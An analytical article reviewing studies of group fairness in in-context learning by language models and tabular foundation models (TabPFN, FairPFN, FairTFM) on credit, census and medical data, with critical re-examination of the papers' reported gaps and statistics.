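Azime and colleagues tested ten models on loan records. Eight were versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 with 8 to 70 billion parameters, and two were 7-billion-parameter FinMA models tuned for finance. Without examples, most did no better than a dummy model that gives everyone the same answer, and none beat logistic regression when the records were in JSON style. Most therefore started with small gaps, so the formula predicts that examples will usually widen them.

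Fairness declined in both the Ghanaian and US data as the researchers added examples. In the Ghanaian data, no model had an equal opportunity gap of more than 6 points with the JSON-style format and no examples. With eight examples, gaps exceeded 10 points in some formats. In the US data, some models already had large gaps before examples were added, such as 17 points for the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-27b. Examples improved F1 by 5% to 60% relative to prompts without them, and most of the improvement came from the first two.

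Writing each row as a string of short phrases or as full English sentences tended to give higher F1 but larger gaps. The format can change both a model's assumptions about an applicant and how well it learns from the examples, so it could affect either $G_0$ or $\alpha$.

I would not put much weight on the exact gaps. A model that guessed at random had an equal opportunity gap of 38 points in Germany and 35 in the United States, larger than that of any language model in the same zero-shot comparison. The German test set had 200 people. If 40 of them were creditworthy women and 100 were creditworthy men, the standard error of the gap for random guesses would be about 9 points. A gap of 38 would then be very unlikely, so the calculation may contain an error.

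The prompts for the Ghanaian data asked whether an applicant would repay, but according to the dataset's description, the labels record whether the bank granted the loan. Such labels can hide the officers' bias, as in the invented lender's case. In the US data, each loan's ID number strongly influenced the models' answers, although it should have no bearing on whether someone will repay. Azime and colleagues consider this analysis of the models' reasoning inconclusive.

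### Does low accuracy make a gap meaningless?

As with the dummy models in the loan tests, a gap near zero can mean that everyone got the same answer. Without examples, GPT-3.5 classified 98% of both groups in German Credit as good risks, so its parity gap was close to zero. On the same dataset with eight examples, VaultGemma's accuracy and gaps were all 0.00, presumably because none of its answers were usable.

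A large parity gap, however, matters even when a model is inaccurate. Suppose half of each group would repay, and a model approves everyone in group A and no one in group B. Its accuracy is 50%, no better than chance, but its parity gap is 100 points. A lender using this model would reject everyone in group B, including the half who would repay.

In the differential privacy study's COMPAS tests, Gemma-3-1B without examples was 44% accurate and had a racial parity gap of 50 points. It therefore can't have given every case the same answer, which is the paper's explanation for why the models' fairness figures were uninformative. The gap fell to 4 points when the researchers removed race from the records, so the model was responding to race itself. With four random examples, the gap fell to 2 points, but accuracy was only 52.5%, so the smaller gap may only mean that the model had begun giving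 nearly everyone the same answer.

Telling the models to ignore race had inconsistent effects. It reduced Gemma-3-1B's gap from 50 points to 7 but increased Gemma-2-2B's from zero to 37.

Publishing the rate of positive predictions for each group would make it easy to recognize a model that gives everyone the same answer.

### Newer models

None of these experiments used the strongest models of late 2026. Public datasets are also becoming less suitable for testing new models, which may have been trained on the answers. Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, tested Claude Opus 4.6 by leaving every example of one class out of the prompt. A model that learned only from the prompt could not predict the missing class, but Claude recovered the original labels of two well-known datasets almost perfectly. Adult, COMPAS and German Credit are widely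 available too. If a model has memorized them, its predictions without examples may already show a gap close to the one in the data, and adding examples would seem to have little effect.

Garnelo and Czarnecki also found that Claude's accuracy fell as they added columns. With about 16 columns, it did no better on most datasets than a rule that always predicts the most common class. The columns were random mixtures of the original ones, so Claude couldn't use general knowledge about income or education. A bank's table with cryptic column names could lower accuracy in a similar way, and the predictions might then show a small gap between groups only because they were nearly all the same.

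Newer models' own biases may also differ from GPT-3.5's. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports racial gaps of at most 1.6 percentage points in résumé screening for four models released in 2026. The mortgage test in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* found no significant racial difference in the model's confidence. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) found a gender bias favouring women in five models' loan approvals.

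A prior that favours women could hide the effect of examples that favour men. Suppose a model approves women 5 points more often than men without examples, and a lender's past decisions favour men by 17 points. According to the formula, the gap disappears when the examples have a weight of about 0.23. At a weight of 0.6, men are ahead by 8 points. A lender who tested the model with a few examples might find no gap, then create one by adding more.

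## Tabular foundation models: pretraining on synthetic tables and bias in the real one

Developers pretrain TabPFN and similar models on synthetic tables that contain no data about real people, so these models can't have memorized the answers in the Adult dataset or learned associations about who repays loans, as a language model may have. If such a model shows a gap between groups, the gap comes from the user's table or from the way the model learns from tables in general.

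### How a program generates a table

Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025), in *FairPFN*, describe the procedure in detail, following the design of the first TabPFN. A program draws a random structural causal model, which is a set of equations that give each variable as a function of its causes plus noise. In practice, this is a small neural network with random weights. The first layer contains root causes, which nothing else in the model affects, and each later layer is

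$$x_{i+1} = z_i(P_i \cdot W_i^\top x_i + \varepsilon_i).$$

$W_i$ holds the random weights and $\varepsilon_i$ is the noise. The mask $P_i$ deletes some connections so that each variable has fewer causes, and $z_i$ is a simple function such as tanh. Each pass through the network produces one row of the table. The program uses some intermediate values as feature columns and one final value as the label, which it converts to yes or no with a random threshold.

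The transformer then trains by predicting hidden labels in tables, each generated by a new causal model. *Out in the Wild* (Papastergios and Gounaris, 2025) reports that the second version of TabPFN was trained on more than 100 million such tables. When a bank uses the trained transformer, the bank's labelled table replaces the generated one, and the predictions are roughly those Bayes' rule would give if the bank's table had also come from a random causal model.

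Unlike models pretrained on synthetic tables, TabDPT learned from real ones, as Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) note in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*. It could therefore have picked up real social patterns in pretraining.

### Why a synthetic prior might reduce bias

A model pretrained only on synthetic tables has not been trained on data from a real society, so its predictions might be less biased. Liu, Khalil and Goel (2026), in *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens*, give three reasons why. Training on causal relationships may make the model rely less on accidental correlations with race or sex. Training on many different causal models may help it when the support set doesn't represent the population. Its prior may also keep it from overfitting to a small, biased sample.

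These arguments are plausible for chance correlations and small samples, but weak for historical bias. In the invented lender's records, the officers refused people for belonging to group B. Group membership is therefore a real cause of the label, and a model that is good at finding causes should find it. The prior's influence also shrinks as the table grows, as it did in the Bayesian example.

*Do Foundation Models Learn Fair Representations?* (Schiffman, 2025) adds that pretraining rewards TabPFN only for accuracy and that the synthetic tables contain no patterns of real discrimination. Pretraining therefore can't teach TabPFN to recognize or correct those patterns.

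### Gaps about as large as those of older models

Schiffman compared TabPFN with three conventional methods on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. On Adult, the equal opportunity gap between men and women was 9.9 percentage points for TabPFN, 10.2 for logistic regression, 8.8 for a random forest and 8.4 for CatBoost, another method based on decision trees. None of the differences between models was statistically significant.

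The abstract nevertheless gives TabPFN's gap as 3.4 times that of logistic regression. That figure compares unadjusted TabPFN with a logistic regression that used separate decision thresholds for men and women, which reduced its gap to 2.9 points. With the same adjustment, TabPFN's gap was 2.5 points.

*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger comparison, using 120 tasks built from US census survey data. Each task combines one of five questions, such as whether someone earns over $50,000, with one of eight states and one of three sensitive attributes. The models were not given the sensitive attribute of the people they classified. The table gives averages over all 120 tasks, with gaps in percentage points. The equalized odds gap here is the larger of the two differences between groups, rather than their sum or mean.

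| Model | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 | 77.1% | 12.0 | 14.0 | 9.6 |
| TabPFNv2.5 | 77.0% | 12.1 | 14.5 | 9.8 |
| Random forest | 74.5% | 11.3 | 14.7 | 10.0 |
| XGBoost | 74.4% | 11.6 | 14.4 | 9.7 |
| Logistic regression | 72.8% | 10.7 | 13.4 | 9.4 |
| Nearest neighbours | 71.6% | 10.6 | 13.9 | 9.3 |

The two table models were the most accurate and had the largest parity gaps. Kenfack and colleagues conclude that this accuracy comes with a substantial loss of fairness, but the loss is small in this table. The parity gaps of all six models are within 1.5 points of each other, and the random forest had the largest gaps on the other two measures.

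As in Adult, the labels record people's actual circumstances, so these results can't show whether a table model copies unfair decisions. They do show that synthetic pretraining didn't reduce the gaps. Each task had between 3,500 and 12,000 rows. The models received 80% of them, enough that we expect the prior to have little influence.

Recasens and colleagues ran the closest thing to a direct test and found that TabPFN's racial gap on COMPAS grew when its support set came from a prompt with biased examples.

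### A false correlation that reverses

Liu and colleagues tested the first argument for a synthetic prior by adding a misleading column to four datasets. In the training data, the column averaged 1 for people with a positive label and 0 for everyone else, so it helped predict the label. In the test data, it averaged −1 for people with a positive label, so a model that relied on it would get many of them wrong. The table shows accuracy on the test data.

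| Dataset | TabPFN | Random forest | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart (heart disease) | 87% | 68% | 49% |
| Bank (bank customers) | 97% | 94% | 90% |
| Adult | 75% | 77% | 74% |
| Law (law students) | 21% | 56% | 19% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that TabPFN is robust to false correlations. The Heart results support this strongly and the Bank results support it somewhat, but the results on the other two datasets don't. On Adult, 76% of people have a low income, so a model that predicted a low income for everyone would be 76% accurate. TabPFN's 75% accuracy therefore doesn't show that it ignored the column.

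TabPFN's accuracy fell sharply on the Law dataset. The researchers attribute this to the dataset's extreme imbalance. That explanation is likely, because the test's reversal changes the column only for people with a positive label. If the label is passing the bar exam, as is usual for this dataset, most people have a positive label, and a model misled by the column will get most of them wrong.

The misleading column had no connection with race or sex beyond the label itself. The test therefore measures whether a model relies on shortcuts, and a model that passes it could still copy a bias against a group. The test also doesn't show what TabPFN would do with a correlation that is as strong in the test data as in the support set, as it would be for a lender whose officers are still biased.

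### Removing 70% of a subgroup

The second test imitated selection bias. Liu and colleagues removed 70% of a subgroup defined by both characteristics and outcomes, such as women who work long hours in Adult or minority students with high admission-test scores in Law. They gave the models 500 of the remaining rows and compared the results with those from 500 rows of the complete data. The table shows equalized odds gaps in percentage points, averaged over two sensitive attributes.

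| Dataset | TabPFN, biased / clean | Random forest, biased / clean | Logistic regression, biased / clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 8 / 4 | 12 / 7 | 13 / 18 |
| Bank | 18 / 49 | 39 / 50 | 33 / 43 |
| Law | 33 / 49 | 23 / 33 | 27 / 41 |
| Adult | 34 / 29 | 33 / 29 | 37 / 25 |

On Bank, TabPFN's gap was 31 points larger with the clean data than with the biased data. Its gap was also larger with clean data on Law, but on Adult and Heart it was larger with biased data, as expected. The direction depends more on the dataset than on the model. All five models in the study had smaller gaps with biased data on Bank and Law, and larger ones on Adult.

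The Bank result may be partly due to the removal of older people with high incomes, which did not directly target the education and family groups being compared. Another likely reason is that the gap was based on very few people. TabPFN was 99% accurate on Bank, so it would make about ten mistakes in a test set of 1,000 people. Even if all ten affected the same group, a 49-point gap would be possible only if that group had about 20 people with the relevant label. A few different predictions could then move the gap by 31 points.

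Liu and colleagues write that causal pretraining provides "limited to no fairness improvement" under this kind of selection, and their figures support this. TabPFN had the smallest gap on Heart and Bank but no advantage on Adult. On Law, its gap in their table was larger than the random forest's, although they write that it was the smallest. The figures don't show that removing part of a subgroup generally widens gaps.

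The study's results also conflict on whether a synthetic prior helps most when data are scarce. With 500 rows of Adult, TabPFN had a significantly smaller parity gap than the conventional models, according to the text. But in the selection test, which also used 500 clean rows, its parity gap was 16 points, compared with 12 for the random forest and 13 for logistic regression.

### Small groups and rare labels

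When a group is rare in the support set, a table model may base its predictions for that group mostly on people from other groups. Kim and colleagues showed this with TabPFN-3 in a simulation with four groups. Two groups each made up 45% of the support set and the other two 5% each, while the test data had equal numbers from all four. Accuracy was about 66% on average but only about 31% for the worst group. If the other small group did similarly badly, accuracy for the two large groups must have been close to 100%.

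The weights in TabPFN-3's vote among the labelled rows show why. Rows from the test case's own group had 97% of the weight for a typical case from a large group, but 23% for a typical case from a small group. The vote on small-group cases therefore mostly reflected how features and labels were related in other groups.

Kim and colleagues retrained the small part of the model that adjusts these weights, about 0.016% of its parameters, to perform well on its worst-performing group. The own-group share for small groups rose to 56%. The method estimates the groups by clustering similar rows, so a lender that doesn't record the sensitive attribute can use it, although the clusters may not match the groups that the lender cares about.

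Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Label Shift in Tabular In-Context Learning via Test-Time Posterior Adjustment*, found that TabPFN also often favours the most common label in its support set, which hurts its predictions when that label is less common among new cases. This resembles majority-label bias in language models. Their correction, DistPFN, rescales the predicted probabilities without retraining, giving less weight to how common each label is in the support set and more to the model's prediction for the particular case. They report substantial improvements on over 250 datasets when label frequencies had changed.

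A simpler correction is to lower the threshold for predicting the rarer label from 50% to that label's share of the support set. *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification* (McDowell, Stromberg and Sankar, 2026) tested this on TabPFN-2.5, using support sets in which 5% to 30% of rows had the rarer label and test sets with equal numbers of both. Accuracy on whichever label the model predicted worse rose from 45% to 73% on average over 11 datasets, and from 37% to 75% on Adult. Removing rows with the more common label worked about as well. Repeating rows with the rarer label reduced the figure to 26%, apparently because the model overfitted the repeated rows.

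If 10% of past cases had a positive label and new cases are similar, a doubtful case should get a low probability, so I would not call TabPFN's original predictions a malfunction. They look biased in this test because half of the test cases had the rarer label.

Like contextual calibration, these two corrections are not designed to reduce gaps between groups. In the invented lender's files, officers approved 80 of 200 applicants, or 40%, so the method of McDowell and colleagues would set the threshold at 40%. A model that predicts a 60% chance of approval for everyone in group A and 20% for everyone in group B would then approve all of group A and none of group B, as it would with a threshold of 50%.

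### Random errors are easier to ignore than biased ones

TabPFN is very robust to random errors in the labels. In *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, Hu and Ghelichi (2026) gave it 6,000 rows of synthetic data and flipped up to 35% of the labels at random, and its ROC-AUC did not fall. ROC-AUC is the probability that the model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one, so it depends only on how the model ranks cases. *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (2026) reports that, on images, text and audio converted into tables, TabPFN's advantage over older classifiers grew when 10% or 20% of the training labels were wrong.

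Simple arithmetic shows why this should not reassure a lender with biased records. If officers approve a share $p$ of some type of applicant and someone then flips 35% of all decisions at random, the recorded share becomes

$$0.65\,p + 0.35\,(1-p) = 0.35 + 0.30\,p.$$

A type with an 80% approval rate falls to 59%, and one with a 20% rate rises to 41%. The probabilities move towards 50% but keep their order, so a good learner with enough rows can still rank everyone correctly.

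Biased errors change the order in which applicants rank. Suppose the invented lender's officers approved only one in three creditworthy members of group B at every level of risk. Group B applicants with a 90% chance of repaying would then have a recorded approval rate of 30%, lower than that of group A applicants with a 40% chance. With more rows, the model predicts this wrong order with greater confidence.

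Hu and Ghelichi also added as many as 128 columns that were related to the two informative ones. Accuracy didn't fall, but some of the model's attention moved to the new columns, and one of the original two sometimes no longer ranked in the top two. In a loan table, proxies for group could similarly share influence with the group column, so a low importance score for that column would not show that group has little effect.

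Errors in the features can affect people whose own records are correct. Papastergios and Gounaris put missing values, wrongly scaled numbers and swapped categories into 67 datasets and measured how far TabPFN's internal representation of each new case moved. When the support set contained errors, the representations of correct new records also changed, and more so as errors became more common. Swapped categories had the largest effect. The study measured representations and did not compare groups, but its results suggest that careless record-keeping could make predictions worse even for applicants with correct records.

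### FairPFN: training a model to predict a fair outcome

Table models copy their support sets because pretraining rewards them for it, and researchers can change that reward. FairPFN, by Robertson and colleagues, learns from biased tables but has to predict fair labels. The procedure has four steps:

1. The program draws a random causal model and makes one of the root causes the sensitive attribute, with two possible values.
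2. It generates a table in the usual way. The sensitive attribute can affect both the features and the label, so this is the biased table.
3. It sets every connection that leads out of the sensitive attribute to zero and calculates the labels again. These are the fair labels.
4. The transformer receives the biased table as its support set and predicts labels for further biased rows. The program scores the predictions against the fair labels.

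Training covered about 1.5 million causal models and took roughly three days on a single graphics card. The result approximates

$$p(y_f \mid x_b, D_b) \propto \int p(y_f \mid x_b, \phi)\, p(D_b \mid \phi)\, p(\phi)\, d\phi,$$

where $\phi$ is a possible causal model, $D_b$ the biased support set, $x_b$ the new case and $y_f$ its fair label. This is the same Bayesian average as before, except that the model predicts a fair label from biased evidence.

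FairPFN aims for counterfactual fairness, which means a person should get the same prediction they would get if they belonged to the other group and everything not caused by group membership stayed the same. Earlier methods needed someone to specify which variables cause which. FairPFN infers this from the table, so the user only has to say which column is the sensitive attribute. The model also receives that attribute for each new case.

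FairPFN relies on the strong assumptions that the attribute has exactly two values and shares no hidden causes with the outcome. It also tries to remove every effect of the attribute, including effects that pass through something like income, which a lender may have a legitimate reason to consider. The fair outcome can't be determined from the table alone. The invented lender's records are consistent with officers unfairly penalizing group B, which would make the fair approval rate 60%, but also with officers favouring group A, which would make it 20%. FairPFN has to average over such possibilities using its prior.

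### FairTFM: hiding the group from the model

Kenfack and colleagues took a different approach with FairTFM, which aims for equal rates between groups. It has no separate fair labels. Instead, pretraining discourages the model from representing anything that reveals a person's group:

1. The program generates a synthetic table, removes a random column and treats it as the sensitive attribute. If the column is numerical, the program divides it into groups of random sizes.
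2. The transformer receives the labelled rows together with their group. For the new rows, it receives the features but a placeholder in place of the group.
3. One output layer, or head, predicts the label of each new row, and a second head predicts its group. Both use the same internal representation.
4. Training improves both heads. But when the correction signal from the second head reaches the transformer, a gradient reversal layer multiplies it by −1, so the transformer changes in the direction that makes the group *harder* to predict.

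In effect, the transformer minimizes

$$\text{error on the label} - \lambda \times \text{error on the group},$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much fairness counts. The sensitive column changes from table to table, so the model can't simply learn to ignore one kind of feature. It has to work out from the support set which features are proxies for the group in this particular table.

The table compares the results on the 120 census tasks, again with gaps in percentage points.

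| Model | Accuracy | ROC-AUC | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2.5 | 77.0% | 0.801 | 12.1 | 14.5 | 9.8 |
| FairPFN | 69.0% | 0.695 | 4.3 | 7.8 | 6.9 |
| FairTFM, λ = 0.7 | 72.9% | 0.754 | 7.7 | 9.8 | 6.5 |
| FairTFM, λ = 10 | 71.1% | 0.743 | 6.3 | 7.6 | 5.1 |
| FairTFM, λ = 25 | 68.8% | 0.731 | 5.9 | 7.2 | 2.5 |

Kenfack and colleagues summarize this as a 32–75% improvement in fairness for a 2–11% loss of accuracy. The fairness improvement is relative to TabPFNv2.5, but the 2% loss is relative to XGBoost. Relative to TabPFNv2.5, the loss is 5–11%, or 4 to 8 percentage points. Some of that loss comes from FairTFM being a small research model. An equally small model without the fairness components was about as accurate as FairTFM with $\lambda = 0.7$ and had larger fairness gaps, so at that setting the fairness training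 itself seems to reduce accuracy only slightly.

A further test supports this explanation. On income data from Alabama, the researchers trained a classifier to predict people's sex, race or age group from each model's internal representation, and scored it by ROC-AUC, where 0.5 is chance. The classifier scored 0.746 on the small model without fairness training and 0.542 on FairTFM with $\lambda = 25$. The small model had never received the attribute for those people, so its representation must have preserved proxies for it.

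FairPFN has the smallest parity gap in the table even though it was designed for a different kind of fairness. Kenfack and colleagues write that FairTFM can beat it on both fairness and accuracy, but only versions of FairTFM saved earlier in training have a smaller parity gap, and a user would need real test data to choose among them.

The results on 12 further tasks from datasets such as Adult, COMPAS and German Credit are more dramatic but harder to interpret. With $\lambda = 25$, the parity gap was only 1.1 points and accuracy 70.8%. Three of the 12 tasks use Adult, where predicting a low income for everyone is about 76% accurate, so some of the small gaps may come from giving nearly everyone the same answer. The model still ranked people better than chance (ROC-AUC 0.737), but its yes-or-no decisions could be much more uniform than its scores.

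FairTFM also has no information about which past decisions were wrong. If it hid group membership perfectly, its best prediction for every applicant to the invented lender would be the overall approval rate of 40%. The parity gap would disappear, but 60% of each group would repay, so the predictions would still be too low for both groups.

When a bank assesses a new applicant, FairPFN needs the sensitive attribute of both the past applicants and the new one, while FairTFM needs it only for the past applicants and can handle more than two groups. A lender that has never recorded the attribute can't use either model.

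## Medical studies: example sets drawn from patients

### When cost stands in for need

Medical records can contain biased labels even when every entry is correct. A well-known case is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined its scores for 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at one large hospital, along with their costs and health records. This help was meant for people with complex health needs, but the label the algorithm predicted was each patient's total medical cost in the following year.

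Cost is a poor measure of need because care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. At the score that triggered automatic selection for the program, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients averaged 3.8. If equally sick patients had received equal scores, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of those selected instead of 17.7%.

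The developers built this algorithm by ordinary training, but a table model with the same records as its support set would probably have the same bias, since even an accurate prediction of cost is a biased measure of need. Deleting race from the table wouldn't remove the bias, because the algorithm was biased without using race. Comparing predictions with the labels wouldn't reveal the bias either, because the predictions of cost were about equally good for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995.

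Even comparing the groups' average labels would be misleading, because the label might seem to favour Black patients slightly. Their care cost 12% more than White patients' care on average, but they had 58% more chronic illnesses.

Choosing a different label reduced the bias. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the same data, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group with total cost as the label and 26.7% with the number of active chronic conditions. A hospital using an in-context learner could make this change by replacing one column of the support set. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) reports that a test for this kind of label bias worked with only 1,024 patients.

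The algorithm's supplier, in a reply quoted by Healthcare Finance News, called the conclusions misleading, partly because doctors' knowledge of their patients was also supposed to guide selection. Doctors at this hospital reviewed many of the patients but corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Their share would have been 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random, and 26.9% if those with the most predicted chronic conditions had been chosen.

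### Changing the disease rate within one group

In the cost example, the bias was already in the records. In *BiasICL* (Xu, Janizek and colleagues, 2025), the researchers themselves controlled the difference between patient groups. They tested three commercial models from 2024 that accept images and text: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

One task was to say whether a skin lesion was malignant, using photographs of either light skin (Fitzpatrick types I–II) or dark skin (types V–VI). Biopsies had confirmed the labels. The other task was to detect pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays of men and women. Those labels were less reliable because they came from software that read radiologists' reports. The test sets had 104 skin images and 100 X-rays, each split evenly between the two groups. Each condition was equally common in both groups, so an accurate model would predict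 it equally often for each.

Xu and colleagues measured three effects separately. The first was ordinary majority-label bias. The nearly linear trend already mentioned had two outliers, both of which occurred when every X-ray example was positive.

To measure what they call group majority-label bias, they kept the number of examples fixed and varied the difference between the groups' disease rates. For instance, a prompt could contain mostly malignant lesions on dark skin and mostly benign ones on light skin. They calculated a propagation slope from how the difference between the groups' average predictions changed in response.

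Most of the models copied the pattern in their examples. The largest difference between groups was about 30 percentage points for skin lesions and closer to 10 for X-rays. Part of each gap may have existed before the model saw any examples. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, already predicted malignancy about 20 points more often for dark skin.

Medical studies provide the most direct evidence so far that in-context learners copy differences between groups of people when they judge individual cases. If a clinic photographs dark skin mostly when it already suspects cancer, its example set will have a high malignancy rate for dark skin, even if its doctors are unbiased and every label is right. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) found in *Fairness in Multi-modal Medical Diagnosis with Demonstration Selection* that common ways of choosing examples also leave patient groups unbalanced.

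### Does the model need to recognize the group?

Xu and colleagues suggest that the effect was larger for skin because the models could recognize the groups more easily. All three models identified skin type very accurately without examples. Even with up to 50 examples, they were much less accurate at identifying a patient's sex from an X-ray, though still better than chance. If this is right, models will copy group differences more as they get better at recognizing groups.

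This could explain the difference. By the earlier arithmetic for proxies, if perfect recognition of sex produced a gap of 30 points, recognizing it in 80% of X-rays would produce a gap of about 11.

However, the tasks also differed in many other ways, including the disease, the images and the overall share of positive cases. In the reviews published with *BiasICL*, one reviewer noted that GPT-4o seemed better than the other models at recognizing sex from X-rays, yet its pneumothorax predictions varied less. Xu and colleagues replied that safety training may discourage a model from using sex in a medical judgment. If so, recognizing a group doesn't reliably lead a model to copy the bias in its examples.

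All three models refused to guess race from X-rays, but they may still have been able to recognize it, and it may have influenced their predictions. Earlier image models trained to identify patients' self-reported race from X-rays did so very accurately. A better test would use one disease and one set of images, and vary only how easily the model can recognize a patient's group.

### A gap that appeared with balanced examples

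For their third measure, Xu and colleagues gave both groups the same disease rate in the examples and increased the number of examples. They expected a more diverse prompt to reduce bias. Without examples, GPT-4o predicted malignant skin lesions at nearly the same rate for both skin-tone groups, but with balanced examples it predicted malignancy about 10 percentage points more often for dark skin. Gemini's gap, which was about 20 percentage points without examples, shrank modestly. On the X-rays, neither model developed a clear gap between men and women.

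The mixture formula predicts what happened with Gemini, because examples with no gap should dilute a gap that comes from the prior. It doesn't predict the result for GPT-4o, where both the prior and the examples had little or no gap. Perhaps GPT-4o learned from the examples to treat dark colouring in a lesion as a sign of cancer, then applied this to dark skin in general. The experiment can't test that explanation, and Xu and colleagues don't identify a cause.

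Adding examples also changed GPT-4o's F1 score for each group. F1 here combines the share of cancers the model found with the share of its cancer predictions that were right. The score rose for dark skin and fell for light skin, whether the examples showed only dark skin, equal numbers of both, or only light skin. If this result holds up, a hospital can't assume that adding examples from a group will improve the model's performance on that group.

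The changes in F1 and the 10-point gap may have the same cause. If the model predicts cancer more often for dark skin, it would find more of the cancers there, which could raise F1. It would also miss more cancers on light skin if it predicts cancer less often there.

The test set is very small for this kind of comparison. Each group had 52 images, about 12 of them malignant, so a gap of 10 points is about five images. A model that finds 6 of 12 cancers and raises 6 false alarms has an F1 of 0.50. Finding two more cancers would raise its F1 to 0.62.

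The reviewers raised this problem, and also noted that the study used only three runs and did not systematically test other prompt wordings. Xu and colleagues accepted that the F1 results might be more sensitive to the small sample, but argued that average predictions depend less on which images are in the test set. They reported that most, but not all, of their comparisons between prompts with more and fewer positive labels were statistically significant. The evidence for group majority-label bias is therefore stronger than the evidence for harm from balanced examples.

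All three models are now about two years old. Research on the general problem continues, for example in *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (2026), but nobody appears to have published a repeat of this experiment with the strongest models of late 2026. Those models may recognize patient groups better, which would increase copying if the hypothesis is right. They may also diagnose the images better, which would reduce the examples' influence.

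### Confidence that is less reliable for older patients

A doctor who checks only the cases a model is unsure about needs the model to be well calibrated. A well-calibrated model is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%, for example. *Exposing and Mitigating Calibration Biases and Demographic Unfairness* (Shen, Szeto and colleagues, 2025) measured calibration in GPT-4o-mini with four labelled patients as examples. The prompts also stated the patient's sex or age group. The table shows the difference between groups in calibration error, in percentage points, before and after a correction called CALIN.

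| Task | Gap by sex, before / after | Gap by age, before / after | Accuracy, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma in eye photographs | 4.8 / 1.5 | 19.4 / 9.5 | 78% / 79% |
| Skin cancer | 5.0 / 4.4 | 30.3 / 3.1 | 75% / 75% |
| Fluid around the lungs in X-rays | 4.9 / 3.7 | 23.3 / 1.6 | 66% / 69% |

The gaps between patients under 60 and older patients were four to six times as large as those between men and women. For skin cancer, the figures are consistent with a model that is about 98% confident in its predictions for both age groups but right for only 61% of older patients and 92% of younger ones. This could happen if the model rarely predicts cancer, since older patients have it more often.

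These gaps may have little to do with the examples. Shen and colleagues did not test the model without examples, and they drew only one set of four patients for each dataset. Their results show that a few-shot medical model can be much more overconfident for one group than another, but they don't show that the examples caused the difference.

CALIN extends contextual calibration to images. It gets a general correction by querying the model, without an image, about whether "an arbitrary fundus" (the back of the eye) shows glaucoma. It then repeats the query for each group, with wording such as "an arbitrary fundus of a male", to get that group's correction. If a group's correction is very different from the general one, CALIN mostly uses the general one.

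On the skin images, the general correction alone left the age gap at 29.8 points. The group corrections alone reduced the gap to 22.7 points but lowered accuracy to 65%. Combining the two reduced the gap to 3.1 points.

As with loans, group corrections can remove real differences. Glaucoma is more common in older people, but CALIN assumes that, without an image, the model should give every age group a 50% probability of having it. Error rates can also differ between groups even when calibration is equal. Shen and colleagues report an equalized odds ratio, which is 1 when groups have the same error rates. On the eye photographs, CALIN raised it only from 0.20 to 0.34.

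### One past patient in a prompt about intensive care

Researchers have also tested in-context prediction on written patient records. *Unveiling Performance Challenges of Large Language Models in Low-Resource Healthcare* (2024) reports that language models predicted higher risks of death for older and African American patients and were less accurate for these groups. Stating patients' demographic details in the prompt reduced the parity gap in most cases for GPT-4, but not for the other models.

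In *Improving Fairness of Large Language Model-Based ICU Mortality Prediction via Case-Based Prompting*, Zhang, Long and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce such gaps with carefully chosen examples. They asked Qwen3-32B, an open language model, to predict which intensive-care patients would die in hospital, using data from their first day. The test set had 13,546 patients, of whom 14.5% died.

Their method has three steps:

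1. The researchers ran the model on other patients and collected about 400 cases that it got wrong. For some of these cases, GPT-4's prediction changed substantially when they altered only the patient's sex, age or race, so they marked the case as possibly biased.
2. For each new patient, a search looked for past cases with similar demographics, then chose the one with the most similar clinical measurements.
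3. The prompt included that case with its true outcome and a note on the type of bias. About 30% of new patients had no sufficiently similar case and got the ordinary prompt.

Overall ROC-AUC rose from 0.806 to 0.873, slightly above the 0.866 of XGBoost, a conventional model. The next table shows the share of deaths that the model failed to predict. The difference in this share between two groups is their equal opportunity gap.

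| Groups compared | Deaths missed, no past case | Gap in points | Deaths missed, with a past case | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men / women | 30.6% / 22.3% | 8.3 | 25.9% / 25.6% | 0.3 |
| Under 60 / 60 and over | 14.3% / 32.3% | 18.0 | 17.0% / 29.6% | 12.6 |
| White / Black | 25.1% / 19.3% | 5.8 | 25.3% / 24.8% | 0.5 |
| White / other | 25.1% / 33.6% | 8.4 | 25.3% / 27.5% | 2.2 |
| White / Asian | 25.1% / 24.3% | 0.8 | 25.3% / 22.2% | 3.1 |

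Zhang and colleagues emphasize that some gaps fell by more than 90%. But the gap between White and Black patients closed because the model missed more deaths among Black patients, while the figure for White patients hardly changed. The gap between men and women closed partly because the model missed more deaths among women. A hospital that looked only at the gaps would count both changes as improvements.

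The gap between White and Asian patients grew, but this result means little because the test set had only 154 Asian patients. If they died at the average rate, about 22 of them died, and one death more or less would change the figure by 4.5 points.

The paper's figures also conflict. Zhang and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper that the model with past cases detected 85% of deaths, and so missed 15%. But in the table above, it missed at least 17% in every group, so the overall figure can't be 15%. Until they explain the discrepancy, we can't be sure how the method affected each group.

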